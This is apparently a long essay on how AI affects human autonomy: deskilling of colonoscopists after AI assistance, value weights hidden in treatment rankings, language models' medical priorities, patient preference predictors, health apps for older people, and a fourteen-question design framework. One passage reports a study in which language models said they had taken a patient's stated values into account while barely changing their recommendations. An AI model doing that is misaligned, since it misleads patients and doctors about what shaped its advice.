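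Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of a procedure determined whether the software was on, so the doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The study compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months or so before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the software arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

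Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

With the software on, the rate in the later period was 25.3 percent, which was better than the doctors' unassisted rate at the time but no better than their unassisted rate a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit found in randomised trials of the software may come from doctors performing worse in the unassisted procedures used for comparison.

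### What its design cannot show

Later procedures were assigned at random, by date, to use the software or not, but the comparison between before and after was not randomised, and no group of doctors went without the software throughout. So anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. One big change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software. The new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test whether they did.

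The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. This could mean that better doctors lose more skill, but unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when skill hasn't changed.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention. Three months is a short time to forget something done for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI support may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. The difference matters because a reminder may be enough to restore a doctor's concentration, but a lost skill needs practice.

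Other doctors offered different interpretations. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter named after the study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried, because they think doctors have begun to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

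### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

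| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it. The apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 percent disappears in the statistical analysis. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because about 17 months passed on average between their first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

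Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. If so, the loss may be temporary. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on that explanation. It examined a hospital that had the software in half its examination rooms for three years. Across 4,712 matched patients, unassisted detection did not decline, and the doctors who were best at the start kept improving. However, other improvements over the three years could have hidden a loss, and the study did not randomise patients.

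The size of the growths may explain more of the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 millimetres. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the decline may have been mostly in less dangerous growths, which the Norwegian measure could partly miss. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the Polish study could not have detected a modest change in them.

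A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern, that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without it found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. Such distraction would be a serious form of automation bias, but a gap this large could also mean that more of the patients with cancer happened to be examined without the software.

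Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study, which seems right because two later studies did not find the same decline. If the decline was real, a lapse of attention is a more plausible explanation than a lasting loss of skill. None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who have used the software since they were students. The closest evidence comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which found, in a study of only six doctors, that those trained with the software later did better when working independently.

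### When losing a skill harms autonomy

Suppose a sailor has forgotten how to find her position by the stars because GPS does it for her. She still decides where to sail and why, and she understands her options as well as before. She has lost one means of carrying out her decisions. She may be in danger if the receiver fails in mid-ocean, so she has good reason to keep a sextant on board, though mainly for safety.

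Losing the ability to weigh options is different, because people use that ability to decide what to delegate and to notice when delegation has gone wrong. The sailor knows she can't navigate by the stars, but someone who no longer compares options still gets an answer whenever they ask, and may never find out that they have become worse at judging answers. Some people do notice, such as the Claude users who said they could not think for themselves without it.

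Subías-Beltrán and colleagues agree that deskilling isn't necessarily bad, and they name health, education and security as sectors that will still depend on human judgement. But sorting by sector is too coarse. A hospital can let software plan its staff rota without much loss to anyone's autonomy, and a person can lose an important skill that belongs to none of the three sectors, such as the ability to judge whether to leave a job.

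Evidence that AI weakens people's judgement is still thin. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects some of it. People who have relied more on GPS over their lives have poorer spatial memory when they have to find their own way, and a three-year follow-up found the same pattern. In a 2025 essay-writing experiment, people who had used a language model remembered less of their own essays and continued to do worse when they later wrote unaided. Bengio and colleagues add a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. But people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and how well people remember an essay doesn't measure their judgement. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive and several findings are correlational.

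The fear that new tools will erode people's abilities is old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about printing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues reply that a calculator replaces one narrow function, whereas AI can replace analysis and judgement. They add that nobody designed calculators to maximise the time people spend using them, and that calculators never learned their users' habits. Their point about judgement is the strongest, and they concede that the one about habits applies only to systems that remember their users. These differences are reasons not to be reassured by the earlier cases, but they don't show that the feared loss is happening.

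People relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Margondai and colleagues accept this but argue that the delay while someone relearns a skill can itself be dangerous, since a pilot or doctor may need the skill at once. Their argument is weaker for most personal decisions. Someone choosing a pension can usually take a month to relearn how to compare funds, provided they realise they need to.

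### Danaher's defence of outsourcing

The philosopher John Danaher has defended handing tasks over to software even if people lose some skill. As Lara and del Valle summarise his argument, some tasks are valuable in themselves, while people do others, the instrumental ones, only to get something else. If software takes over the tedious instrumental tasks, people may get worse at them but gain time and energy for what matters to them. For example, a man who no longer spends his evenings comparing flights can spend them with his children.

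Lara and del Valle object that even instrumental tasks exercise skills that are part of choosing, including searching, comparing, deliberating and self-control. Someone who stops using these skills on small matters may lose them for large matters too. They cite experiments in which people who put more effort into remembering or solving something did better at it later. They also cite doubts about whether anyone can separate instrumental tasks from valuable ones, or assign different mental abilities to each.

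Insofar as the objection claims that skills carry over from small tasks to large ones, it needs more evidence. None of the studies above tested whether people who let software find their flights make worse decisions about their careers. Outsourcing a skill on that list also doesn't always reduce autonomy. The man who asks his bank to lock his gambling payments until morning outsources self-control, which helps him live as he wants to.

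A better version of the objection is that people often find out what they want by searching. Suppose a woman looking for a flat tells an assistant that she wants a balcony. If she visited ten flats herself, she might discover that she cares much more about quiet. If the assistant shows her only one flat with a balcony, it does what she asked, but she misses the comparisons that might have changed her mind. Danaher's distinction doesn't help her, because the search looked instrumental when she handed it to the assistant.

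This problem doesn't arise with choices like flights, where few people learn much about themselves by comparing the options, so Danaher is probably right about those. For the flat, the assistant could do the tedious part and leave the comparison to her by showing her several flats that differ in ways she hasn't mentioned. But she would have to spend a few afternoons visiting them. Bengio and colleagues point out that people often delegate for convenience, so she may prefer to take the first flat.

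## Treatment recommendations and the patient's own values

A patient can't try two cancer treatments and keep the better one, so she depends heavily on what other people tell her about each. Some hospitals have used software that goes further and ranks the treatments.

### The weight inside a ranking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment A gives a patient a 62 percent chance of surviving five years and a 30 percent risk of lasting disability. Treatment B gives her 57 percent and 5 percent. The software ranks them by

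score = survival − w × risk

where w sets how many points of survival cancel out one point of disability risk.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 57 | A |
| 0.1 | 59 | 56.5 | A |
| 0.2 | 56 | 56 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 47 | 54.5 | B |

A is 5 percentage points better on survival and 25 percentage points worse on disability, so the ranking changes at w = 5/25 = 0.2. Among 100 patients like her, A would keep 5 more alive and leave 25 more disabled. Whether A is the better choice for her depends on how she would cope with the disability and what she wants the extra years for.

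Research can improve the percentages. If a larger trial put A's survival rate at 60 percent, for example, the order would change at 0.12 instead. But no trial can find the right value of w, because that is up to the patient. Whether developers choose a value for w or rank treatments by survival alone, which amounts to setting w to zero, they give the software a goal before the patient has said anything.

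### McDougall's argument and Di Nucci's reply

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall criticized Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, it ranked them by how much they lengthened life, not by the quality of that life. McDougall objected that the ranking was not based on the patient's own values, and that the system did not encourage doctors and patients to notice that values were involved at all, so they could mistake the top treatment for the correct answer. She warned that such systems could bring back paternalism, and proposed "value-flexible" ones that rank treatments by each patient's goals.

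Paternalism usually means acting in someone's interests against their expressed preference. The word doesn't quite fit a treatment ranking made before the patient has expressed one. But paternalistic doctors in the past often didn't ask their patients what they wanted either, and McDougall's complaint is about this failure to ask.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that McDougall confuses advice with decisions. In his view, the software provides evidence, and the doctor and patient then decide together. He argued that doctors have always presented patients with ranked options, so an objection to ranking applies to them too. He also argued that machine learning is better able than an overworked oncologist to take account of each patient's values.

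Di Nucci is right that a ranking isn't a decision and that doctors' rankings contain values too. However, he assumes that the discussion afterwards can undo the effect of the ranking. In the medical imaging studies described earlier, doctors often followed wrong suggestions from software, even though they were looking for errors of fact. A doctor who sees A marked "recommended" has even less reason to suspect that the label depends on a value of w that her patient would reject.

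Di Nucci ends by worrying that McDougall's remedy, which includes the patient's values in the calculation, may make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is a good objection to software that returns only a personalised answer, because a doctor who saw "B" could not tell whether the trial results or the patient's dislike of risk had put it first. But the software could show the four percentages separately and add that A comes first only for patients who would accept 25 more disabilities per 100 in exchange for 5 more survivors. The doctor would then have the medical evidence, and the patient could weigh survival against disability without having to name a number.

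### Measuring the weights in a language model

Watson ran into problems in routine use, according to *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*. Patients and doctors can now ask a language model instead, but it has no weight *w* that anyone could inspect or change.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, inferred the weights from the models' choices. They used 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and labelled how each option affects the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. They gave each dilemma to 12 models ten times and to 25 American physicians once. Then they fitted the formula

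log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where each Δ measures how much better option 1 does on one principle than option 2, and each w is the weight that best explains the choices.

The physicians often disagreed with each other, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases. Most models' priorities fell within the range found among individual physicians, but four models gave autonomy only 6 to 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group.

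These percentages are less reliable than they look because they depend on how people labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. However, the same models remained closest to the physicians, and most of those furthest from them remained furthest. The test also forced a choice between two options, whereas a good doctor might first ask more questions. Companies have since released newer models.

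The model's consistency matters more than any particular weight it assigns. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, but a hospital that relies on one model applies the same priorities to every patient. Someone who asks that model a second time will probably get the same answer and may mistake it for a second opinion.

A patient can tell a model what she values, but this may not change its recommendation much. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases based on notes about Medicaid patients and added a sentence about what the patient wanted, such as quality of life over length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). They reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4.

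A small change isn't necessarily a mistake. In the example above, a patient whose w rises from 0.3 to 0.9 should get B both times. The study also used only two cases, and nobody checked the models' ratings against a doctor's. But it gives patients a reason not to be reassured when a reply mentions their wishes, because the models mentioned them whether or not the recommendation changed. Requiring one model to list the patient's values before answering didn't help, since its ratings then changed slightly less than before.

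### What the patient has to know

Informed consent requires adequate understanding, so a doctor may have to tell the patient if AI measured her tumour, estimated her chances of survival or ranked her treatments. But nobody expects a doctor to list every instrument, and "we used AI" would tell the patient very little.

A better test is whether the information could change her decision. The doctor should tell her which goal the ranking is based on whenever another reasonable goal would put a different treatment first. The doctor should also tell her if the survival estimates come from much younger patients. The software's role in measuring the tumour probably doesn't matter to her choice if a radiologist has checked the measurement. Some patients will care about AI for other reasons, such as what happens to their records, and a general notice that invites questions would help them.

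Basu describes a proposal for labels, like those on food, that disclose the values in a medical AI system. The labels could help doctors choose a system, but one label per model might be too crude. One of the models he tested recommended more aggressive treatment in the heart case than in the cancer case. He used only one case of each, so the difference may have come from the cases themselves.

Some recommendations come from models so complex that even experts can't explain how they reached the result. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025) argue in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* that this can impair patients' autonomy. Whether it does depends on which part experts can't explain. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without fully knowing how they work, and patients can reasonably consent to them if good trials show that the drugs work. Likewise, the patient can accept the 62 percent figure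 without knowing how the model calculated it, provided someone has tested the model on patients like her.

She can't accept an unexplained value of w on those terms, because no test could show that it was right for her. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* makes the related argument that AI which makes value-laden recommendations must be justifiable to the patient. She needs to know why this treatment suits someone with her aims, which a technical account of the model's inner workings would not tell her. A doctor who can't tell her why shouldn't present the recommendation as settled.

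### Whether a patient may refuse AI

A competent patient can always refuse the treatment that software recommends, but it's less clear that she can refuse to have software involved at all. On Di Nucci's view, respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision but not in producing the advice. This suggests that she has no more right to exclude a computer than to exclude a textbook.

That reasoning is hasty, because people also have preferences about how others reach decisions about them. Such a preference is easy to honour if a doctor can rank two treatments without the software. It is much harder to honour if the software is built into the scanner, or if a specialist would have to spend hours doing the software's work while other patients wait. In such cases, other duties can outweigh the duty to respect autonomy. A right to have a doctor independently review the recommendation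 is easier to defend than a right to care without any AI. It also fits with Corfmat and colleagues' observation that medicine places growing importance on patients' ability to ask for another medical opinion.

### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

All of this assumes a patient who can speak for herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

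The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. But relatives misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor that would infer S's wishes from surveys of what people of her age, sex and background tend to want. Critics replied that this treats her as a typical young woman and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version called the P4. Developers would further train a language model on material from S herself, such as emails, medical records, and questionnaires she had answered while she was well. Her family and doctors could then ask it about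 the feeding tube. It would also predict how certain she would be and how she would want others to make the decision, for instance how much to involve her parents.

The case for the P4 is strongest for people who have no relatives, or whose relatives disagree. The P4 could also relieve relatives of some of the responsibility for deciding. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to family involvement once they knew that relatives often don't know what patients want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else supported using predictors, but many wanted to decide for themselves how to use them. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

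### Why a prediction is not a decision

Patients have authority over their treatment because the decision is theirs, whether or not others could have predicted it. When a competent patient refuses an amputation, her refusal counts even if everything in her past suggested that she would agree. The same is true of the patient in Jaworska's example, who had always said he would refuse invasive treatment but then wanted it. A predictor would probably have got his choice wrong, and nobody should have held him to its prediction.

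*Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two parts of substituted judgment, the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on that decision. Even a perfect personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would resolve only the question. If a patient can still decide, a prediction should never replace asking her.

But S can't decide, and her husband's answer is also a prediction. The objection shows that no substituted judgment is an exercise of the patient's own autonomy, not that the P4 is worse than he is. Unlike the P4, though, he shares a life with S, can be questioned by other people, and has to live with the result. She might have wanted him to decide for those reasons, even if he was more likely to be wrong. Earp and colleagues accept that people can have such preferences. They want use of the P4 to be voluntary wherever possible,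 and at least initially they would let whoever has legal authority over the decision choose what role it plays.

Critics have also argued that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for the P4 than for relatives. If S had told her husband that she would never want a feeding tube, he could report this without understanding why, and nobody would object. That is true, but his report would have authority only because he was passing on S's own statement. The P4 is meant for cases in which she left no such statement.

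Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this into a dilemma. If S's emails contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family can read them, with more context than the model preserves. If they contain none, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based at best on what people in general want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, imagine a P4 that cites an email in which a man said he would never want to live on like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. This example seems to support the first half of the dilemma, because a search tool that found the email would have been enough.

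The dilemma leaves out cases in which the evidence is real but scattered, such as hundreds of remarks about dependence, religion and pain, none of which is decisive alone. A model might combine these remarks better than a tired relative could. But relatives would find the model's answer hardest to check in these cases, and they could trust a confidently worded paragraph in S's own style more than they should.

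### Tests of preference predictors

Nobody had formally tested a full P4 by April 2026, when Earp and colleagues published their reply to critics. The closest medical test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), applied other machine-learning methods to survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, and all three models predicted better than the participants' partners did. Starke and Jox, who worked on the study, had earlier criticised the P4 as overly optimistic.

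An example with invented numbers shows how much a predictor like this could help. Suppose there are only two options, the predictor is right 70 percent of the time, a husband is right 67 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 83 percent of the time. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The predictor would help more in S's case, where her husband and parents disagree. If they are equally reliable, their opposing views cancel out and the prediction is still right 70 percent of the time. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a predictor and a family often rely on the same evidence.

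Sim and colleagues tested a language model more directly. Fifteen people in Singapore each trained an AI agent to act for them and then considered five scenarios about resuscitation, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the agent 86.7 percent of the time. However, they had just told it their preferences, so the study doesn't test whether a model can discover values that people haven't stated. Participants disagreed about what such an agent should do. Some wanted help working out their own wishes, some wanted an advocate to defend those wishes against their families, and others would let it decide as long as a human signed off.

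Nobody can check whether a prediction about S is correct. If her doctors withdraw treatment, she will die, and even if she recovered, her view might have changed. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictors on competent people who answer hypothetical questions, and where possible on people who are close to losing capacity. This allows a fair comparison between the accuracy of predictors and relatives, but people don't always choose in a crisis what they said they would choose in a questionnaire.

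Preference predictors may be more promising when used before a person loses capacity. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for this change. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project now describes its system as a "patient co-pilot" that shows which values drive each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. Ballantyne and Style, two commentators whom Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive for the person to correct and approve. This answers the objection about decisions, because the person decides and the prediction only helps them prepare. But a completed form is also a default, and people may sign it without reading it. The software could leave the most important questions blank and offer its suggestions only after the person has answered.

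### Daily coaching in old age

Some health software makes recommendations every day, whereas a patient may choose between two cancer treatments only once. *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging* (Tiribelli and Calvaresi, 2024) examines systems that suggest meals, exercises and social activities to older people, or help them stop smoking. In practice, most of these systems follow rules written by people, because health data are sensitive and mistakes can hurt someone. Researchers increasingly propose combining such rules with machine learning.

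Tiribelli and Calvaresi sort the risks by three conditions of autonomy. The first is competency, the ability to govern oneself. An app that relies on users' reports of their own fitness may recommend exercises that injure them, and people who depend on it for every choice may lose their own skills. The second is authenticity, which suffers when a medically correct suggestion conflicts with someone's values, or when the app reshapes their preferences to fit a narrow set of options. The third is relatedness, the social support that people need to act with confidence. Stereotypes about old people can affect all three conditions, for example if an app offers every 80-year-old the same gentle hobbies.

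Suppose a 78-year-old widow has high blood pressure, and her app advises her each week to skip the salty Sunday lunch that her friends cook. Each suggestion is reasonable. After a year her blood pressure is better, but she has lost touch with most of her friends. The app's score includes salt but gives no weight to company, just as a ranking by survival alone gives none to disability. A doctor might have noticed at a check-up that she was lonely, but nobody asks her about that when she uses the app.

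According to Tiribelli and Calvaresi, the World Health Organization considers maintaining and promoting autonomy crucial to active ageing. They list two meanings of autonomy: making personal decisions by one's own rules and preferences, and living with little or no help from others. The two can conflict in a case like this, because the app may help the widow live independently for longer while leaving her less say in how she spends her Sundays.

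Tiribelli and Calvaresi regard the persuasion built into these systems as legitimate because, unlike manipulation or coercion, it leaves people free to choose. This is too generous, because health apps use rewards and group chats as well as reasons, and these can work through habit or embarrassment. A smoker who stays off cigarettes because his group would see him fail may be glad of the pressure, but he should be able to choose whether to be put under it, and to leave the group without losing the rest of the app.

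Tiribelli and Calvaresi propose consent forms that fit each user's abilities and a private space where users can describe how they want to live, without anyone being allowed to use that information to sell them things. They do not test either remedy or measure how often the risks occur. The private space would help the widow only if what she wrote there changed the score, for instance by exempting Sunday lunch from the salt limit and adjusting her other meals. Her priorities may change as she ages, so the app should prompt her to review them every few months and after events such as a fall or a bereavement.

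## Fourteen questions for the people who build a system

The developers of the widow's app had data on salt but none on company, and nobody asked them about the difference. They probably never decided that only salt matters. In *Safeguarding Autonomy* (March 2025), Subías-Beltrán and colleagues propose fourteen questions that could reveal such effects while developers can still change the design. They call the framework diagnostic because it is meant to locate possible harm to users' autonomy, not to prescribe a remedy.

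### How the framework grew

The work began in 2022, when Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, in *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning*, reduced autonomy to two conditions: being well informed and being able to make free decisions. They wanted a plain definition because engineers can't build to a vague term. A law can simply require non-discrimination, for example, but researchers have defined it mathematically in several mutually exclusive ways, so an engineer has to pick one. The three thought Laitinen and Sahlgren had explained well why autonomy matters, but without the technical analysis a developer needs.

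A 2023 paper by Subías-Beltrán and colleagues described the hazards at four stages of a system: design, data, model and use. For example, it criticised ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures for training image recognition. Until 2020, ImageNet sorted photographs of people by their presumed occupation and sexual orientation, among other things, without asking them. Another hazard is a model that has to answer every query, even when it is very uncertain, so that users rely on little more than a guess. A developer could learn from these warnings but would still have to work out what to check.

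The 2025 version turns the hazards into questions and arranges them on a grid. One side has four phases:

- The world, where developers decide what task the system is for, given how things are and how they ought to be.
- Knowledge representation, where they turn reality into data and labels.
- The model, which covers training, measures of performance and any parts that come from other companies.
- Prediction, which covers putting the system to use and its effects on the world.

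The other side has four parts of decision-making: becoming competent to decide, being informed, forming the options, and choosing. The last three come from the four abilities that doctors assess when a patient's capacity to consent is in doubt. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues combine understanding and appreciation into being informed, match reasoning with forming the options, and match stating a choice with choosing. They add competence because people have to learn to make decisions before anyone can inform them about a particular decision.

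The grid is a poor match for reasoning. Appelbaum's patient reasons about the amputation by comparing the options and explaining why she prefers one, while her surgeons are responsible for assembling those options. Someone can have a complete list of options and still be unable to compare them, and the grid has no separate place for that problem.

### The questions and the harms behind them

All four questions about the world concern competence, because people now learn to make their own decisions in a world that already contains these systems. Questions about the later phases deal more with information, options and choice.

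| Phase | Question for the developers | Harm to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Could the system change how users see themselves, and how? | People leave it to form their opinions, or come to feel less capable than others |
| The world | What does it decide by default, what effect do you expect, and how do you assess that effect? | Features such as autoplay teach people that deciding is unimportant |
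| The world | Does it suit all ages and medical conditions among its intended users? If not, whom did you leave out, and why? | People who already have less control over their lives face new obstacles |
| The world | Do you explain its limits in plain terms, and how do you know that people understand? | Users think it is objective and stop insisting on deciding for themselves |
| Knowledge representation | How do you check that the data are representative and that outside factors haven't distorted them? | Users base decisions on wrong information |
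| Knowledge representation | Is the range of possible outputs rich enough for the decisions users face, and how did you confirm this? | Users mistake an incomplete list of options for a complete one |
| Knowledge representation | Do you say whom the system is for, and what could go wrong for anyone else? | People outside that group act on results that don't apply to them |
| The model | Can users get reasons for a recommendation in a form they can respond to? | They can't challenge it, and miss opportunities |
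| The model | Can the system forget a person, and by what method? | People can't withdraw |
| The model | Does it mainly optimise for personalisation, and what might the loss of variety do? | Users see a narrower range of information and views |
| The model | Have you identified every component made by others, and its limits? | Weaknesses that the team doesn't know about reach the user |
| Prediction | Does the field require specialist knowledge, and how do you make sure that users have it? | People gradually lose the ability to decide without the system |
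| Prediction | Could it affect people's control over their data, or their freedom from interference in decisions? | Fear of exposure makes people act against their own preferences |
| Prediction | Do its input data come from earlier models, and how do you handle feedback loops? | The system reinforces an outdated picture of its users |

Some of these questions cover only part of the harm they are supposed to reveal. The question on specialist knowledge is about whether users are qualified, but deskilling happens to people who were qualified at the start. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study were highly experienced, so a hospital could have correctly answered that they were qualified and still missed any later decline. A better question would be how the hospital will find out whether its doctors are getting worse at working without the software.

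The question about forgetting has a similar problem. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues argue that people should have an alternative to using the system, but a company can delete a person's data without offering one. Deletion is also hard to do properly, because erasing a record doesn't undo its effect on the numbers a model has already learned. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what it would mean for a model to forget.

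They describe the questions as proxies for larger problems and do not claim to cover everything. That is a fair reply to complaints about wording, but a weaker one to the list's serious omission. No question is directly about what the system is designed to maximise or who chose that goal, though the one on personalisation comes closest. The developers of the widow's app could answer all fourteen without mentioning that its score counts salt but not companionship.

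### Misalignment between data, world and ideal

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, but Subías-Beltrán and colleagues use "misalignment" for gaps between the data, the world as it is, and the world as it ought to be. Their example is software meant to predict whether someone will commit another crime. The records contain only rearrests and reconvictions, which depend on what the police find out.

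Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two districts, 40 of every 100 people released from prison reoffend. Police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first district, which has many patrols, and a quarter in the second. The records show 30 rearrests per 100 people released in the first district and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate people from the first district as three times as risky, although they are no more likely to reoffend. Testing the model on next year's records will not reveal the mistake, because those records will reflect the same difference in policing.

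More patrols in the second district would make the data more accurate, but they would not bring the world any closer to the ideal. Suppose people in the first district really did reoffend more often because few local employers hire anyone with a criminal record. A judge might see the higher rate as a reason for longer sentences, while a city council might see it as a reason to pay for job placements. More data cannot settle how a system should handle such a disparity, which Subías-Beltrán and colleagues treat as a design choice in their 2023 paper. Developers can assume that the disparity has a genuine cause that the system should reflect, or that it results from history and social structures and the system should correct for it.

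This matters for the judge's autonomy, because a judge who reads "risk of reoffending" above a number that measures rearrest is misinformed. It matters much more to the defendant, who doesn't use the software. Most of the fourteen questions are about "end users", so a developer could answer them carefully while hardly thinking about the person who goes to prison. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid this problem by starting from everyone a system affects.

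### A job recommender put to the test

Imagine a public employment office runs an app that shows each jobseeker ten vacancies a day. Its developers trained it on past users' job histories and on which of their applications led to interviews. One user, Ana, is 52. She managed a warehouse for many years and has just qualified as a bookkeeper.

When asked about the range of outputs, the developers reply that the app assigns each person to the occupation of their last job and ranks only vacancies in that occupation. Ana's list therefore cannot include bookkeeping jobs, and training the system to rank more accurately would not change that. To help her, the developers have to change the categories, for example by letting users name the occupations they want to enter.

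When asked whether users get reasons they can respond to, the developers say the app labels each vacancy "matches your profile", which Ana can do nothing with. If the app listed its reasons, such as her warehouse experience and the distance from her home, she could delete the first and keep the second. This also requires a design change, because the software has to record each reason separately and produce a new list of vacancies when she deletes a reason.

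The question on personalisation is different, because even a full and honest answer doesn't tell the developers what to do. Suppose that after these changes the model gives Ana a 12 percent chance of an interview for each warehouse job she applies for and a 3 percent chance for each bookkeeping job. Ten applications would bring her an average of 1.2 interviews if all were for warehouse jobs, 0.3 if all were for bookkeeping, and 0.75 if she split them equally. The developers can report that ranking by the chance of an interview would fill her list with warehouse jobs, but they still don't know how many of the ten places should go to bookkeeping.

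Subías-Beltrán and colleagues hold that the end user should have the leading role in deciding how much authority the system gets, which suggests letting Ana set the split herself. That seems right, but many users will never open the settings, so the office has to choose a default. A man with rent due on Friday may want any job as soon as possible, while Ana may be willing to wait a year for the right one. Her 3 percent may also partly reflect employers' prejudice against beginners in their fifties. The prediction could then be accurate but the outcome unfair, and the office would have to decide whether its app should adapt to that prejudice.

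### Why the questions go to people

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues address the questions to practitioners, the people who build and train the system, because they carry out the design decisions. Laitinen and Sahlgren give a philosophical reason for asking people about their work instead of holding the machine responsible. A person who blocks someone's path may be violating a duty, while a river that does so breaks no rule. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare machines, which fit neither case, to hearts and clocks. A heart ought to pump blood and a clock ought to show the time, but neither has a duty to do so, and neither is guilty of anything if it fails.

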